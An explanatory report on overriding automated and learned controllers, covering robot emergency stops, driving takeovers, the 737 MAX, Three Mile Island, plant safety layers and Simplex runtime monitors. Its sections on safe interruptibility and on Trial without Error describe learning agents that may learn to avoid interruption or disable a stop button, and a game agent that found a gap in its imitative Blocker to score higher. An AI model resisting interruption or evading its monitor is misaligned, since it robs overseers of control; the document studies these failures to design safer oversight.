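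Breaking a beam or pressing the emergency stop sent a signal to a safety-rated computer, which sent a stop command to the robot by radio. Up to that point, the design used conventional safety components that engineers know how to assess. The robot had no contactor to cut its power. Instead, its own ordinary computer received the command and signaled the walking program to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. Ding and colleagues call the difference between this arrangement and a certified power cut the "fail-passive gap".

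They interrupted communication with the robot in four ways, such as switching off the radio access point, and tried each three times. In all 12 trials, the robot stopped in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and stayed on its feet. This is encouraging, but 12 successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 22%. All four methods interrupted the signal outside the robot's walking program, which kept working, so the trials did not test what happens if the walking program itself fails. That is when an operator would most want to stop the robot.

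Ding and colleagues also added up the longest delay at each stage:

| Stage | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Safety computer's input | 10 ms |
| Safety computer's program cycle | 40 ms |
| Radio transmission | 39 ms |
| Robot receives the command | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 1,000 ms |

They give the total as about 1.1 seconds and call it a worst case, but that total includes a 39-millisecond delay that applies only when the radio link is working. If the link fails, the watchdog may wait up to 192 milliseconds before it triggers the stop, which brings the total to nearly 1.3 seconds, the same as the slowest trial.

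These times determine how far the light curtain has to be from the robot. The standard calculation assumes a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so they would cover about 2 metres in 1.3 seconds. That is more than the shorter side of the cell, even before adding an allowance for reaching through the beams or for a robot walking towards the person. Ding and colleagues left measurements of the stopping distance to a later study.

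Stopping faster could make matters worse, because an abrupt halt can knock the robot off balance, and a robot with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues mention a separate project that trained a program to predict whether a robot can still stop safely and to intervene while a safe stop is possible. They note that such a program gives a probability, which is not enough for certification.

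They describe the balanced standstill as an "active safe state" and tentatively compare it to a Category 1 stop. But while the robot keeps its power on to stand, the standstill looks more like a Category 2 stop, which wenglor rules out in the event of danger. It also falls short of a strict safe state, because it lasts only while the walking program works. A robot that could crouch or sit down before its power went off would come closer.

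### Shared and traded control

An override also needs a rule for conflicting commands from the person and the automation. In a car with traded control, only one of them steers at a time, while under shared control both apply force to the steering wheel and the car follows the combined result.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and traded control in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each of 24 drivers completed four drives with each type of control, overtaking slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The car held 50 km/h and the drivers had no pedals. Once in every drive, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to steer away.

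In the traded mode, the driver took over by applying more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque to the wheel, which is a light touch. If the torque stayed below that level for more than one second, the automation gradually took the steering back.

Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner with shared control than with traded control, and they intervened more often. However, George and colleagues timed the reaction differently in the two modes. They used the moment the driver's force began to oppose the automation's for shared control, and the moment the driver gained authority for traded control. Some of the difference in reaction time may come from this. Two measures with the same definition in both modes also favoured shared control, but by less. Drivers' peak steering force was 0.57 standard deviations lower, and the shortest time to a collision was 0.35 standard deviations longer.

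Drivers also rated how much in control they felt. Quicker reactions went with a weaker feeling of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. They suggest that a late correction has to be larger and may therefore feel more like being in charge. If so, asking operators whether they feel in control is a poor way to test whether an override works.

The drivers were 23 to 36 years old, came from the university's student and research community, and had been told that the automation might cause a collision. George and colleagues used deliberately basic versions of both modes, without features such as audible takeover requests. They present the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method and do not claim that the findings apply to drivers in general.

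The one-second rule is worrying whichever mode is better. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in a second. Drivers may relax their hands on a straight road or while checking a mirror without wanting the automation back. In the experiment, the automation followed a prerecorded path, so it resumed that path whether or not the path was safe. ISO's emergency stop, by contrast, stays in force until someone deliberately resets it.

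Shared control avoids the sudden return of the automation because the automation stays active throughout. A driver therefore has to keep pushing against a faulty system for as long as the fault lasts, and some participants complained of forces that opposed their intentions. Shared control may help drivers notice and correct small errors, but they still need a separate way to disconnect the automation permanently.

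### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when automation keeps reactivating. The plane had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward, which changed how it handled in some unusual manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor to measure that angle.

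Pilots could override MCAS in two ways. They could use a switch on the control wheel to stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement. But according to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), releasing this switch also reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a steep angle. Pilots could also use a pair of cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, but they then had to turn the stabilizer by hand.

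The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes both accidents from preliminary data. On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds, the crew corrected this, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. During one six-minute period, it activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each activation but did not fully undo the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

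Incomplete corrections added up because each activation moved the stabilizer by a set amount, regardless of its current position. If pilots undid 80% of each movement, five activations would leave the stabilizer as far out of position as one uncorrected activation. Eventually, pulling on the control column would no longer be enough to raise the nose.

A different crew had faced the same false reading on the same aircraft's previous flight. They used the cutout switches, adjusted the stabilizer by hand and landed safely. So a lasting override existed and worked, but the pilots had to realise they needed it while dealing with several other warnings.

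On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently used the cutout switches. By then MCAS had activated twice and left the aircraft out of balance, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The override took hold but did not correct the imbalance. About half a minute before impact, the stabilizer responded to the electric switches again, which suggests that the crew had restored the power. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. Ethiopia's final report of December 2022 named the repeated nose-down commands as the most probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, which adds that the NTSB contested the report.

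Boeing's safety assessment assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement and act immediately. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash put the expected response time at three seconds and found that the crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. When Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, it reproduced only the stabilizer's movement, not the false sensor reading that would cause it, so the pilots did not face the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how such a combination of alerts would affect pilots' responses.

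The redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots' switch no longer resets it. A limit on the stabilizer's movement ensures that the pilots can always control the aircraft with the column alone. The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system.

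MCAS was conventional software with a rule written by engineers, and anyone who read the rule could have worked out that MCAS would keep activating. The accidents are still relevant to learned controllers because the fatal weakness was in the division of authority, meaning how far the software could move the stabilizer and how soon it could act again after a pilot corrected it. Designers have to decide both for any controller, whether its rule is written or learned.

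A learned controller may undo an operator's correction even if nobody has programmed a reset, because it responds to the correction as it would to any other disturbance. An operator who no longer trusts the controller therefore needs to disconnect it from the valve, and the controller must stay disconnected until someone deliberately reconnects it.

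## Mistaken overrides and what the controller learns from them

An operator who disconnects a controller that was working properly makes things worse. If one of the nervous callers at Yokkaichi had stopped the AI for no good reason, the column would probably have used more steam. Letting operators override a controller reduces harm only if the failures they prevent outweigh the errors they introduce.

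### The net benefit of an override

For each decision the controller makes, the expected net benefit of having an override is

p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·C

where p is the chance that the controller is wrong, h is the share of its errors that the operator catches, and L is the loss that catching one avoids. The second term covers the decisions the controller gets right. The operator wrongly intervenes in a fraction f of these, at a cost of C each time.

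Suppose the controller is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, the operator catches half of its errors, and an uncorrected error is 100 times as harmful as a mistaken intervention (L = 100, C = 1). The first term is then 0.05. If the operator wrongly intervenes in 1% of good decisions, the second term is about 0.01 and the override has a net benefit of about 0.04 per decision. If the rate is 6%, the second term is about 0.06 and the plant would be better off without the override. The break-even rate is about 5%.

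*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a similar calculation for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the benefit or harm of each outcome, and the prior probability of a failure. A supplier who reports only how many failures operators catch leaves out much of this information, including how often operators raise false alarms.

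The rate of mistaken overrides, f, is easier to measure than the rate of justified ones, because a good controller gives operators far more chances to intervene wrongly than rightly. The 35-day run at Yokkaichi contained 3,360 decisions, counting one every 15 minutes, and no takeovers, so f was probably below 0.1%. The phone calls may have helped, since asking a colleague is easy and can prevent a mistaken override, although it would also delay a justified one.

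The cost C depends on the kind of override. Refusing a recommendation may lead to a few minutes of slightly worse control, while shutting down a distillation column can lose hours of production, and restarting it has its own hazards. If engineers can reduce C by a factor of ten, operators can be wrong ten times as often for the same total cost.

### Better controllers need more careful operators

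Now suppose engineers improve the controller until it is wrong only once in 10,000 decisions. With the other figures unchanged, the first term falls to 0.005, and the break-even rate for false interventions falls from 5% to 0.5%. An operator who still wrongly intervenes 1% of the time now does more harm than good, because the controller makes too few errors for the correct interventions to outweigh the false ones.

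Operators' behaviour would probably change too. People who rarely see failures tend to miss more of them, which lowers h, but they may also interfere less, which lowers f. If an operator never touches the switch, h and f are both zero, so the override has no value and does no direct harm, though the plant's owner may still be relying on it.

The value of the override also depends on which failures the engineers removed. If they fixed many small errors and left the rare disastrous ones, the average loss per remaining error rises. With p at 0.0001 and L at 1,000, the first term is back at 0.05, and the override is worth as much as it was originally.

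### How people do when they correct good decisions

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task. In over 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an operator can refuse a controller's recommendation.

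Combinations of people and AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI outperformed people.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes it made. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, below the AI's own 73%. If they corrected 9 of its 27 mistakes, they must also have wrongly overridden 13 of its 73 correct answers, an f of about 18%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

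In their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35. The second figure is based on the small minority of results that also measured the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this comparison was exploratory, and other differences between the experiments might explain the result.

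Companies usually install a learned controller because it outperforms their operators, so its routine decisions are like the hotel reviews. Operators may still do better in some conditions, such as when a maintenance crew is working beside the column. The finding on divided tasks suggests putting operators in charge under those conditions and discouraging them from correcting the controller the rest of the time.

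These experiments measure accuracy, which counts every mistake equally, so they do not show that an override is a bad safeguard. In the hotel example, the 22 interventions corrected 9 answers and spoiled 13, which lowered accuracy. They would still be well worth having if each uncorrected mistake did 100 times as much harm as a spoiled answer. The results are stronger evidence that f can be large than that the net benefit is negative.

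Professionals make these mistakes too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Likewise, a few plant operators could make valuable overrides that don't show up in an average over all operators. Plant owners with a good enough simulator could look for these operators by replaying each override to see what the controller would have done.

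A person can also undo a good decision by answering a question wrongly. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus's signals were on. According to the NTSB, the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though it didn't crash. This was not strictly an override, since the car had requested help, and Waymo's cars were themselves unreliable around school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled them in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

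### Three Mile Island

The best-known mistaken override took place on 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping from the reactor. An emergency system automatically began pumping in 1,000 gallons (about 3,800 litres) of water a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators were conditioned to maintain a specified water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling circuit. They interfered with the emergency pumps because they feared that the plant would fill completely with water, which would have made the pressure hard to control. But because the stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer, the level there stayed high while the reactor was running short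 of water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The Commission concluded that the pumps would have prevented the damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had left them alone.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island nevertheless rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause and pointed to other factors that had confused the operators. That judgment is fair, because the operators responded to the reading they had in the way they had learned to. Better motivation or closer attention would not have helped much, since they were already watching, they acted in time and their command took effect.

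The accident also shows that C is not always small. A mistaken intervention in an emergency cooling system can do as much harm as a failure of that system. If C equals L in the earlier example, with p back at 0.001, the break-even rate of false interventions falls from 5% to 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Operators therefore need much stronger grounds for overriding a safety system than for overriding an ordinary controller.

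### Rescues and final authority

People have also rescued systems whose automation failed. On the flight before the first 737 MAX crash, the Lion Air crew rescued the plane by disconnecting the stabilizer motor. In October 2008, one of the three air-data units on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent false readings, and the flight computers responded by twice pushing the nose down sharply. More than 100 people were injured, but the crew regained control and landed in Western Australia.

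Nobody knows how common such rescues are. An operator who prevents an accident may leave only a line in a log, whereas a reactor accident can lead to a presidential commission. Accident reports are therefore likely to make human intervention look worse than it is. Small mistaken overrides also go unreported, which biases the record in favor of intervention.

Aircraft makers differ on whether a pilot can override the flight computer's limits. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have hard limits. In normal operation, the computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than about 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. Boeing's 777 has soft limits. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel resists, but a pilot who applies enough force can bank further.

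In the formula, a hard limit sets both f and h to zero for every command beyond it. It is the better choice if nobody ever has a good reason to exceed the limit and the computer's information is reliable. If a protection acts on a false reading, it can work against the person trying to correct it. The captain of Qantas flight 72, for example, reported that pulling back on the sidestick at first seemed to have no effect.

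Soft limits are meant to reduce f while keeping most of h, because a pilot is unlikely to push through a heavy control by accident. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, which damaged the aircraft but saved nearly everyone from serious injury. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have ruled out that manoeuvre, but a hard limit on bank might have prevented the roll, so the case doesn't settle whether soft or hard limits are better.

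Soft limits have a weakness that matters more for plants than for aircraft. The extra force needed to override them prevents slips, but it does little to stop operators who override deliberately because they misunderstand the situation, as those at Three Mile Island did.

### Bypassing a safety system

Process plants mostly use hard limits for their safety instrumented systems. During normal operation, the operator can trigger a shutdown at any time but cannot simply cancel one. Technicians need to test and repair the sensors without stopping the plant each time, so there is an exception called a bypass, which makes the safety system ignore a particular sensor or leave a particular valve alone.

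IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires a key lock or password on bypass switches. Plants typically also require a permit that states the reason for the bypass, its time limit and what will protect the plant in the meantime, such as a technician watching a separate gauge. A control room display shows the bypass while it is active, and a log records who set it and who removed it.

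The time limit matters because even a short bypass can greatly increase the risk. A shutdown system with a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 is unavailable 1% of the time, on average, because of hidden faults. If technicians also bypass it for 88 hours a year, it is unavailable for another 1% of the time, and the probability roughly doubles to 0.02. If somebody instead forgets to remove a bypass for a month, the probability rises to about 0.09.

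Engineers can also use the log to look for sensors that give false alarms. Repeated bypasses of the same sensor suggest this problem, which they can fix before operators get used to ignoring the sensor. Overrides of a learned controller should be logged in a similar way but should not need a permit, because an operator who has to fill in a form before disconnecting a failing controller may act too late. The switch that disconnects the controller should not affect the safety system, so that an operator who distrusts the controller cannot disable both at once.

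### How interruptions can bias learning

If a controller keeps learning in service, an override may change its future behaviour as well as its present action. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. In a simplified version, each sorting job earns 0.6 points and each fetching job earns 1, since fetching is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Fetching therefore earns 0.5 points on average, and the robot may learn to stay indoors even on dry days.

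Something similar could happen with the water tank. If operators take over whenever the inlet valve opens past 90%, because it looks wrong to them, the controller may learn never to open it that far, even when customers are drawing so much water that the tank needs the extra inflow. A more capable system might learn to prevent interruptions, for example by disabling the button.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if repeated interruptions do not stop it from eventually learning to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. They compare two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, which both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next:

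Q-learning: reward + value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + value of the next action actually taken

Both rules also discount later rewards slightly, but this makes no difference here. Once outside, the robot can fetch a box, worth 1, or return empty, worth 0. An interruption forces it to return empty. Q-learning uses the best next action, so it assigns going outside a value of 1 however often it rains. Sarsa averages over what happened and assigns it 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible, but Sarsa is not. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the calculation with one the robot would have chosen itself.

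The guarantee that the robot will learn the right values requires it to try every action in every situation again and again, which it cannot do if people always stop it in the same place. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the robot ignore some presses of the button, in a proportion that shrinks towards zero. Under one schedule they allow, the proportion after t steps can be as high as 1/log t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. Plants could not accept that in an emergency stop, so they would have to keep a button that always works and do without the guarantee in situations where operators always intervene.

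The result also covers only some learning methods. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether it extends to policy search, which adjusts the control rule directly and is common in robotics. Freezing the controller avoids the problem while it runs, but the problem can return at the next retraining if engineers use plant records that contain overrides.

Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward is correct, so an interruption gives the robot no information about the task. But if rain damages the robot and the reward doesn't account for this, the robot should learn to stay indoors when it rains. Similarly, the cost function doesn't account for a maintenance crew beside the column. Designers have to decide whether the controller should ignore overrides or learn from them, and the right choice depends on how often the operator is right.

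### Training with a person who blocks mistakes

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn from human overrides. The researchers wanted a program to learn by trial and error without ever making a catastrophic error, and they tested their method on three Atari video games. A person watched every frame for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down, and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The program also received a penalty for attempting the catastrophic action. The researchers then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the job.

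This worked in two of the games. The programs learned to play well without a single catastrophe in Pong, where a catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, where it meant shooting one's own defences. Penalties alone were not enough, so the Blocker had to stay on permanently. A Pong program that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophic move about once in 100 episodes, apparently because it kept losing what it had learned about how bad the result was.

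Road Runner was harder because losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but a program could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating that level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there to be caught, and the Blocker apparently failed to recognise that position. Deaths rose almost to the level of a program with no oversight. A safeguard that imitates a person can have gaps, and a learning controller may find them if doing so raises its score.

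Saunders and colleagues then looked through the Blocker's 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes. Twenty minutes of corrections, followed by retraining, cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight. Two of the researchers had made the labels, and they knew exactly what they were looking for.

The method also needs a great deal of labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

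time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But a program that has already learned to avoid catastrophes attempts one only about every 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples from it would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimated a year or more. A person therefore has to watch a safer controller for longer to collect enough examples of what to block.

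### When overrides become training examples

A record of overrides can be very misleading. With the original figures in the net-benefit formula (p = 0.001, h = 0.5 and f = 0.01), the controller is wrong 10 times in 10,000 decisions. The operator catches 5 of these errors and also intervenes wrongly about 100 times. The override is still well worth having, because each catch prevents 100 times as much harm as a false intervention causes. But of the roughly 105 examples labelled "the controller was wrong here", only 5 are labelled correctly, and the 5 errors the operator missed are recorded as good decisions.

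An operator's overrides can therefore be a useful safeguard but bad training data. A controller that learned from these 105 examples would mostly learn the operator's misunderstandings. At Yokkaichi, the controller might have stopped making the valve movements that nobody had thought of, and those movements may have been part of why it saved steam. The problem gets worse as the controller improves. If it made one error in 10,000 decisions, about 99.5% of the overrides would be mistaken.

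Later research on robots has increasingly dropped the assumption that people's corrections are right. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces some of the steps. In HG-DAgger, an early method, a supervisor decides when to take over. A later method, RLIF, penalizes the controller when a takeover starts. The person's own actions do not have to be good, but the person still needs a good reason to take over.

Takeovers can also disrupt the robot's movement. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots, cites evidence that when the person's pose doesn't match the robot's at the moment of takeover, the robot's hand can jump and its later performance can deteriorate. The paper therefore treats intervention data as mixed in quality.

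Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, describe a method that keeps a robot close to what people do where they respond to the same situation in much the same way, as when picking up an object. Where their actions vary, as in movements that need great precision, the robot relies more on its own experience. The method reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time that a leading earlier method needed. However, people can be consistently wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island had all learned the same rule about the pressurizer, and this kind of method would have followed them closely.

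In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They tended to step in after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed for a while, rather than at its first bad action. An override may therefore come well after the mistake that prompted it, and a method that penalises the latest action could penalise the wrong one. The participants' corrections were also worse, on average, than what the robot eventually learned to do, partly because the participants favoured different solutions, such as grasping an object from the other side.

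Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion worth exploring and give the robot a small bonus for following it. This creates a risk opposite to the warehouse robot's. If the bonus also raised the value of the actions leading up to the correction, the robot would learn to get into trouble so that somebody would help. They prevent this by keeping two sets of value estimates and applying the bonus only to the corrected steps. Their method's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of competing methods.

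These results concern how fast robots learn to handle objects, and none shows that a controller can safely learn from overrides in a plant. Plant engineers could keep overrides out of the training data until someone has reviewed them. Checking 105 interventions might take a few days, and the 20 minutes that Saunders and colleagues spent on their labels suggest it would be worth the time. But the review would not find the 5 errors that the operator missed, because nobody intervened and the log has no entry for them.

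## Safety layers that do not depend on the controller

Operators will miss some of a learned controller's errors, so a plant needs other safeguards that can stop an accident without operator action. Such a safeguard is useful only if it still works after the fault that misled the controller or the operator.

### What independence means

Two safeguards are independent if no single fault can disable both. A shutdown system therefore has to work whatever the learned controller commands, and it has to survive whatever made the controller fail. For example, a power cut could stop both the controller and the pump for a reactor's emergency cooling, even though the controller did nothing to the pump. HSE warns that safeguards that have to keep running, such as reactor cooling, depend heavily on power and other supplies. A valve that a spring closes when the power fails does not have this problem.

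### What safeguards can share

Some shared parts are easy to find on a drawing. If one level sensor feeds both the controller and the shutdown system and sticks below the true level, the controller keeps filling the tank and the shutdown never triggers. In 2005, a gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England stuck in this way. The interlocks at Yokkaichi would have the same weakness if they relied on the controller's own sensor. If the controller and the shutdown system run on the same computer, a crash stops both. If they close the same valve, a valve jammed open defeats both. HSE also mentions wiring routes, since a fire can burn through two cables that run side by side.

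The controller and the shutdown system can also share a network connection, and an intruder who can reach both through it may be able to disable both. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, warns that attackers could manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to bypass functional safety measures.

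Duplicating a system does not remove faults in its software. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, cites Liu and Ma's finding that software faults are the main common-cause concern with digital controls in nuclear plants, because every identical copy contains them. The usual defence is design diversity, which means building the second system differently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same argument for learned components and favours different algorithms or sensor types.

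Two copies of a learned controller normally produce the same command from the same readings, so comparing their outputs will not reveal an error that came from training. Two networks trained separately may disagree more often, but if they were trained in the same simulator, both could have learned its inaccuracies.

Maintenance staff can introduce a shared fault by repeating a mistake. A technician who calibrates one transmitter against a faulty reference gauge will probably miscalibrate the next one in the same way.

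Shared design assumptions are the hardest to find. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) says that a training simulator must replicate the real dynamics and cover the conditions in which the controller will work. Suppose the simulator's designers assume that a tank's inlet valve closes in 30 seconds, when it takes two minutes. The controller will learn to start closing the valve too late. If engineers also used the simulator to choose the shutdown limit, the shutdown will be too late, even though the two systems have no equipment in common.

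### An operator who sees only the controller's screen

An operator can easily depend on the controller more than the shutdown system does. Suppose the controller estimates a tank's level from several measurements and displays 78% when the true level is 92%. The operator compares 78% with the target and sees nothing wrong. Paying closer attention would not help, because the screen shows only the controller's estimate.

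The usual figure of one failure in ten does not apply to this operator. If wrong estimates cause 30% of the controller's dangerous failures, the operator misses all of those and perhaps one in ten of the rest. The chance of missing a failure is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

CISA lists a similar risk, in which operators who rely too much on an AI system miss critical safety information because the AI missed it.

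To be independent of the controller, the operator needs a reading that does not pass through it, such as a separate gauge with its own display and alarm. HSE cites guidance that a safety-related alarm system should be independent of the process control system, unless engineers have also designated that system as safety-related. The operator also needs a way to close the valve without going through the controller's computer.

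### What a shared fault does to the numbers

Suppose the operator fails to act one time in ten and the shutdown system fails one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the probability that both occur is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

Now suppose that half of the shutdown system's failures come from its pressure transmitter, and that the same transmitter feeds the operator's alarm. With a probability of 0.005, the transmitter has failed and neither safeguard works. With a further probability of 0.005, the shutdown system fails for some other reason, and the operator then fails one time in ten. The joint probability is

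0.005 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0055

This is five and a half times the figure for independent safeguards. The operator was supposed to reduce the risk tenfold but reduces it by a little under half. Better training would hardly help, since even a perfect operator could reduce the risk only to 0.005. Adding a second transmitter for the alarm would reduce the risk far more.

Engineers often describe shared faults between similar components with a beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable the others. Suppose either of two transmitters can trigger a shutdown and each fails with probability q. The chance that both fail is roughly

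βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If q is 0.01 and there are no shared faults, the probability that two transmitters fail together is 0.0001. If β is 10%, it rises to about 0.0011, nearly all of it from the first term. A third identical transmitter would barely improve on this, because the shared faults would disable it too. If choosing a different type of transmitter cut β to 2%, the probability would fall to 0.0003.

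Shared failures are usually too rare to count at a single plant, so engineers estimate β partly by judging how different the components are and how well the designers separated them. For errors that come from training, β between two identical copies of a learned controller is close to 1.

### When the same alarm counts only once

A safeguard can be independent of one cause of an accident but not of another. *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) applies layer of protection analysis to an accident in which liquid overfills a vessel, the pressure bursts it, and the escaping hydrocarbon catches fire and kills someone. The vessel overfills either because the automatic level control fails or because an operator makes a mistake while filling it by hand at start-up.

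| | Level control fails | Operator error at start-up |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | 0.1 a year | 0.2 a year |
| High-level alarm fails to prevent it | 1 | 0.1 |
| Pressure control fails to prevent it | 1 | 0.1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Someone is close enough to be hurt | 0.1 | 1 |
| Deaths without a shutdown system | 0.0001 a year | 0.00002 a year |

The alarm comes from the level controller, so it gets no credit as a safety layer when that controller has failed. During start-up the controller is in manual mode and its alarm should still work, so the alarm gets credit. Giving it credit may still be too generous if the operator who made the mistake must also respond to the alarm.

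The two causes add up to 0.00012 deaths a year, and the company's target is one in a million, so the shutdown system must fail no more than 0.83% of the time. If the engineers had wrongly counted the alarm against both causes, they would have calculated 0.00003 deaths a year and accepted a shutdown system that failed 3.3% of the time. The real risk would have been four times the target.

Beedle thinks engineers can be too strict about independence. For example, they give pressure control no credit as protection against a level control failure because both loops run on the same control system. But if the loops use separate input and output cards, a fault that disables just those two is extremely unlikely, and Beedle would consider counting the pressure loop. This is reasonable for two conventional loops, but not if one learned controller runs both, because a single bad decision could affect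 both valves whichever cards carry the signals.

The failure rate for the level control, 0.1 a year, is a standard figure for an ordinary control loop. Beedle suspects it is too high, since a plant with 200 loops would then have a dangerous failure every couple of weeks. Engineers have no comparable experience with learned controllers. If such controllers fail at a constant rate, it would take about 30 controller-years without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1 a year.

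### A simple controller in reserve

Besides a shutdown system, engineers can add a runtime monitor, a program that checks the learned controller's actions as they happen and replaces unsafe ones. The oldest common design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the design was originally meant for testing new controllers safely and updating controllers while they were running.

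Simplex has a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted (here, the learned one), a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them. In each cycle, the monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if it took over at the next check. The learned controller stays in charge if it could; otherwise the monitor switches to the simple controller.

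The simple controller doesn't have to do the job well. For a tank, it might just close the inlet valve. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller can propose any action but controls the equipment only while the monitor allows it.

The monitor's designers need to know which states the simple controller can recover from. Suppose the tank's level can rise by 5 percentage points a minute with the inlet fully open and the outlet shut, and the inlet valve takes two minutes to close at a steady speed. The level rises another 5 points after the switch, so the simple controller can prevent an overflow only if it takes over at or below 95%. Switching at 90% leaves a margin of 5 points.

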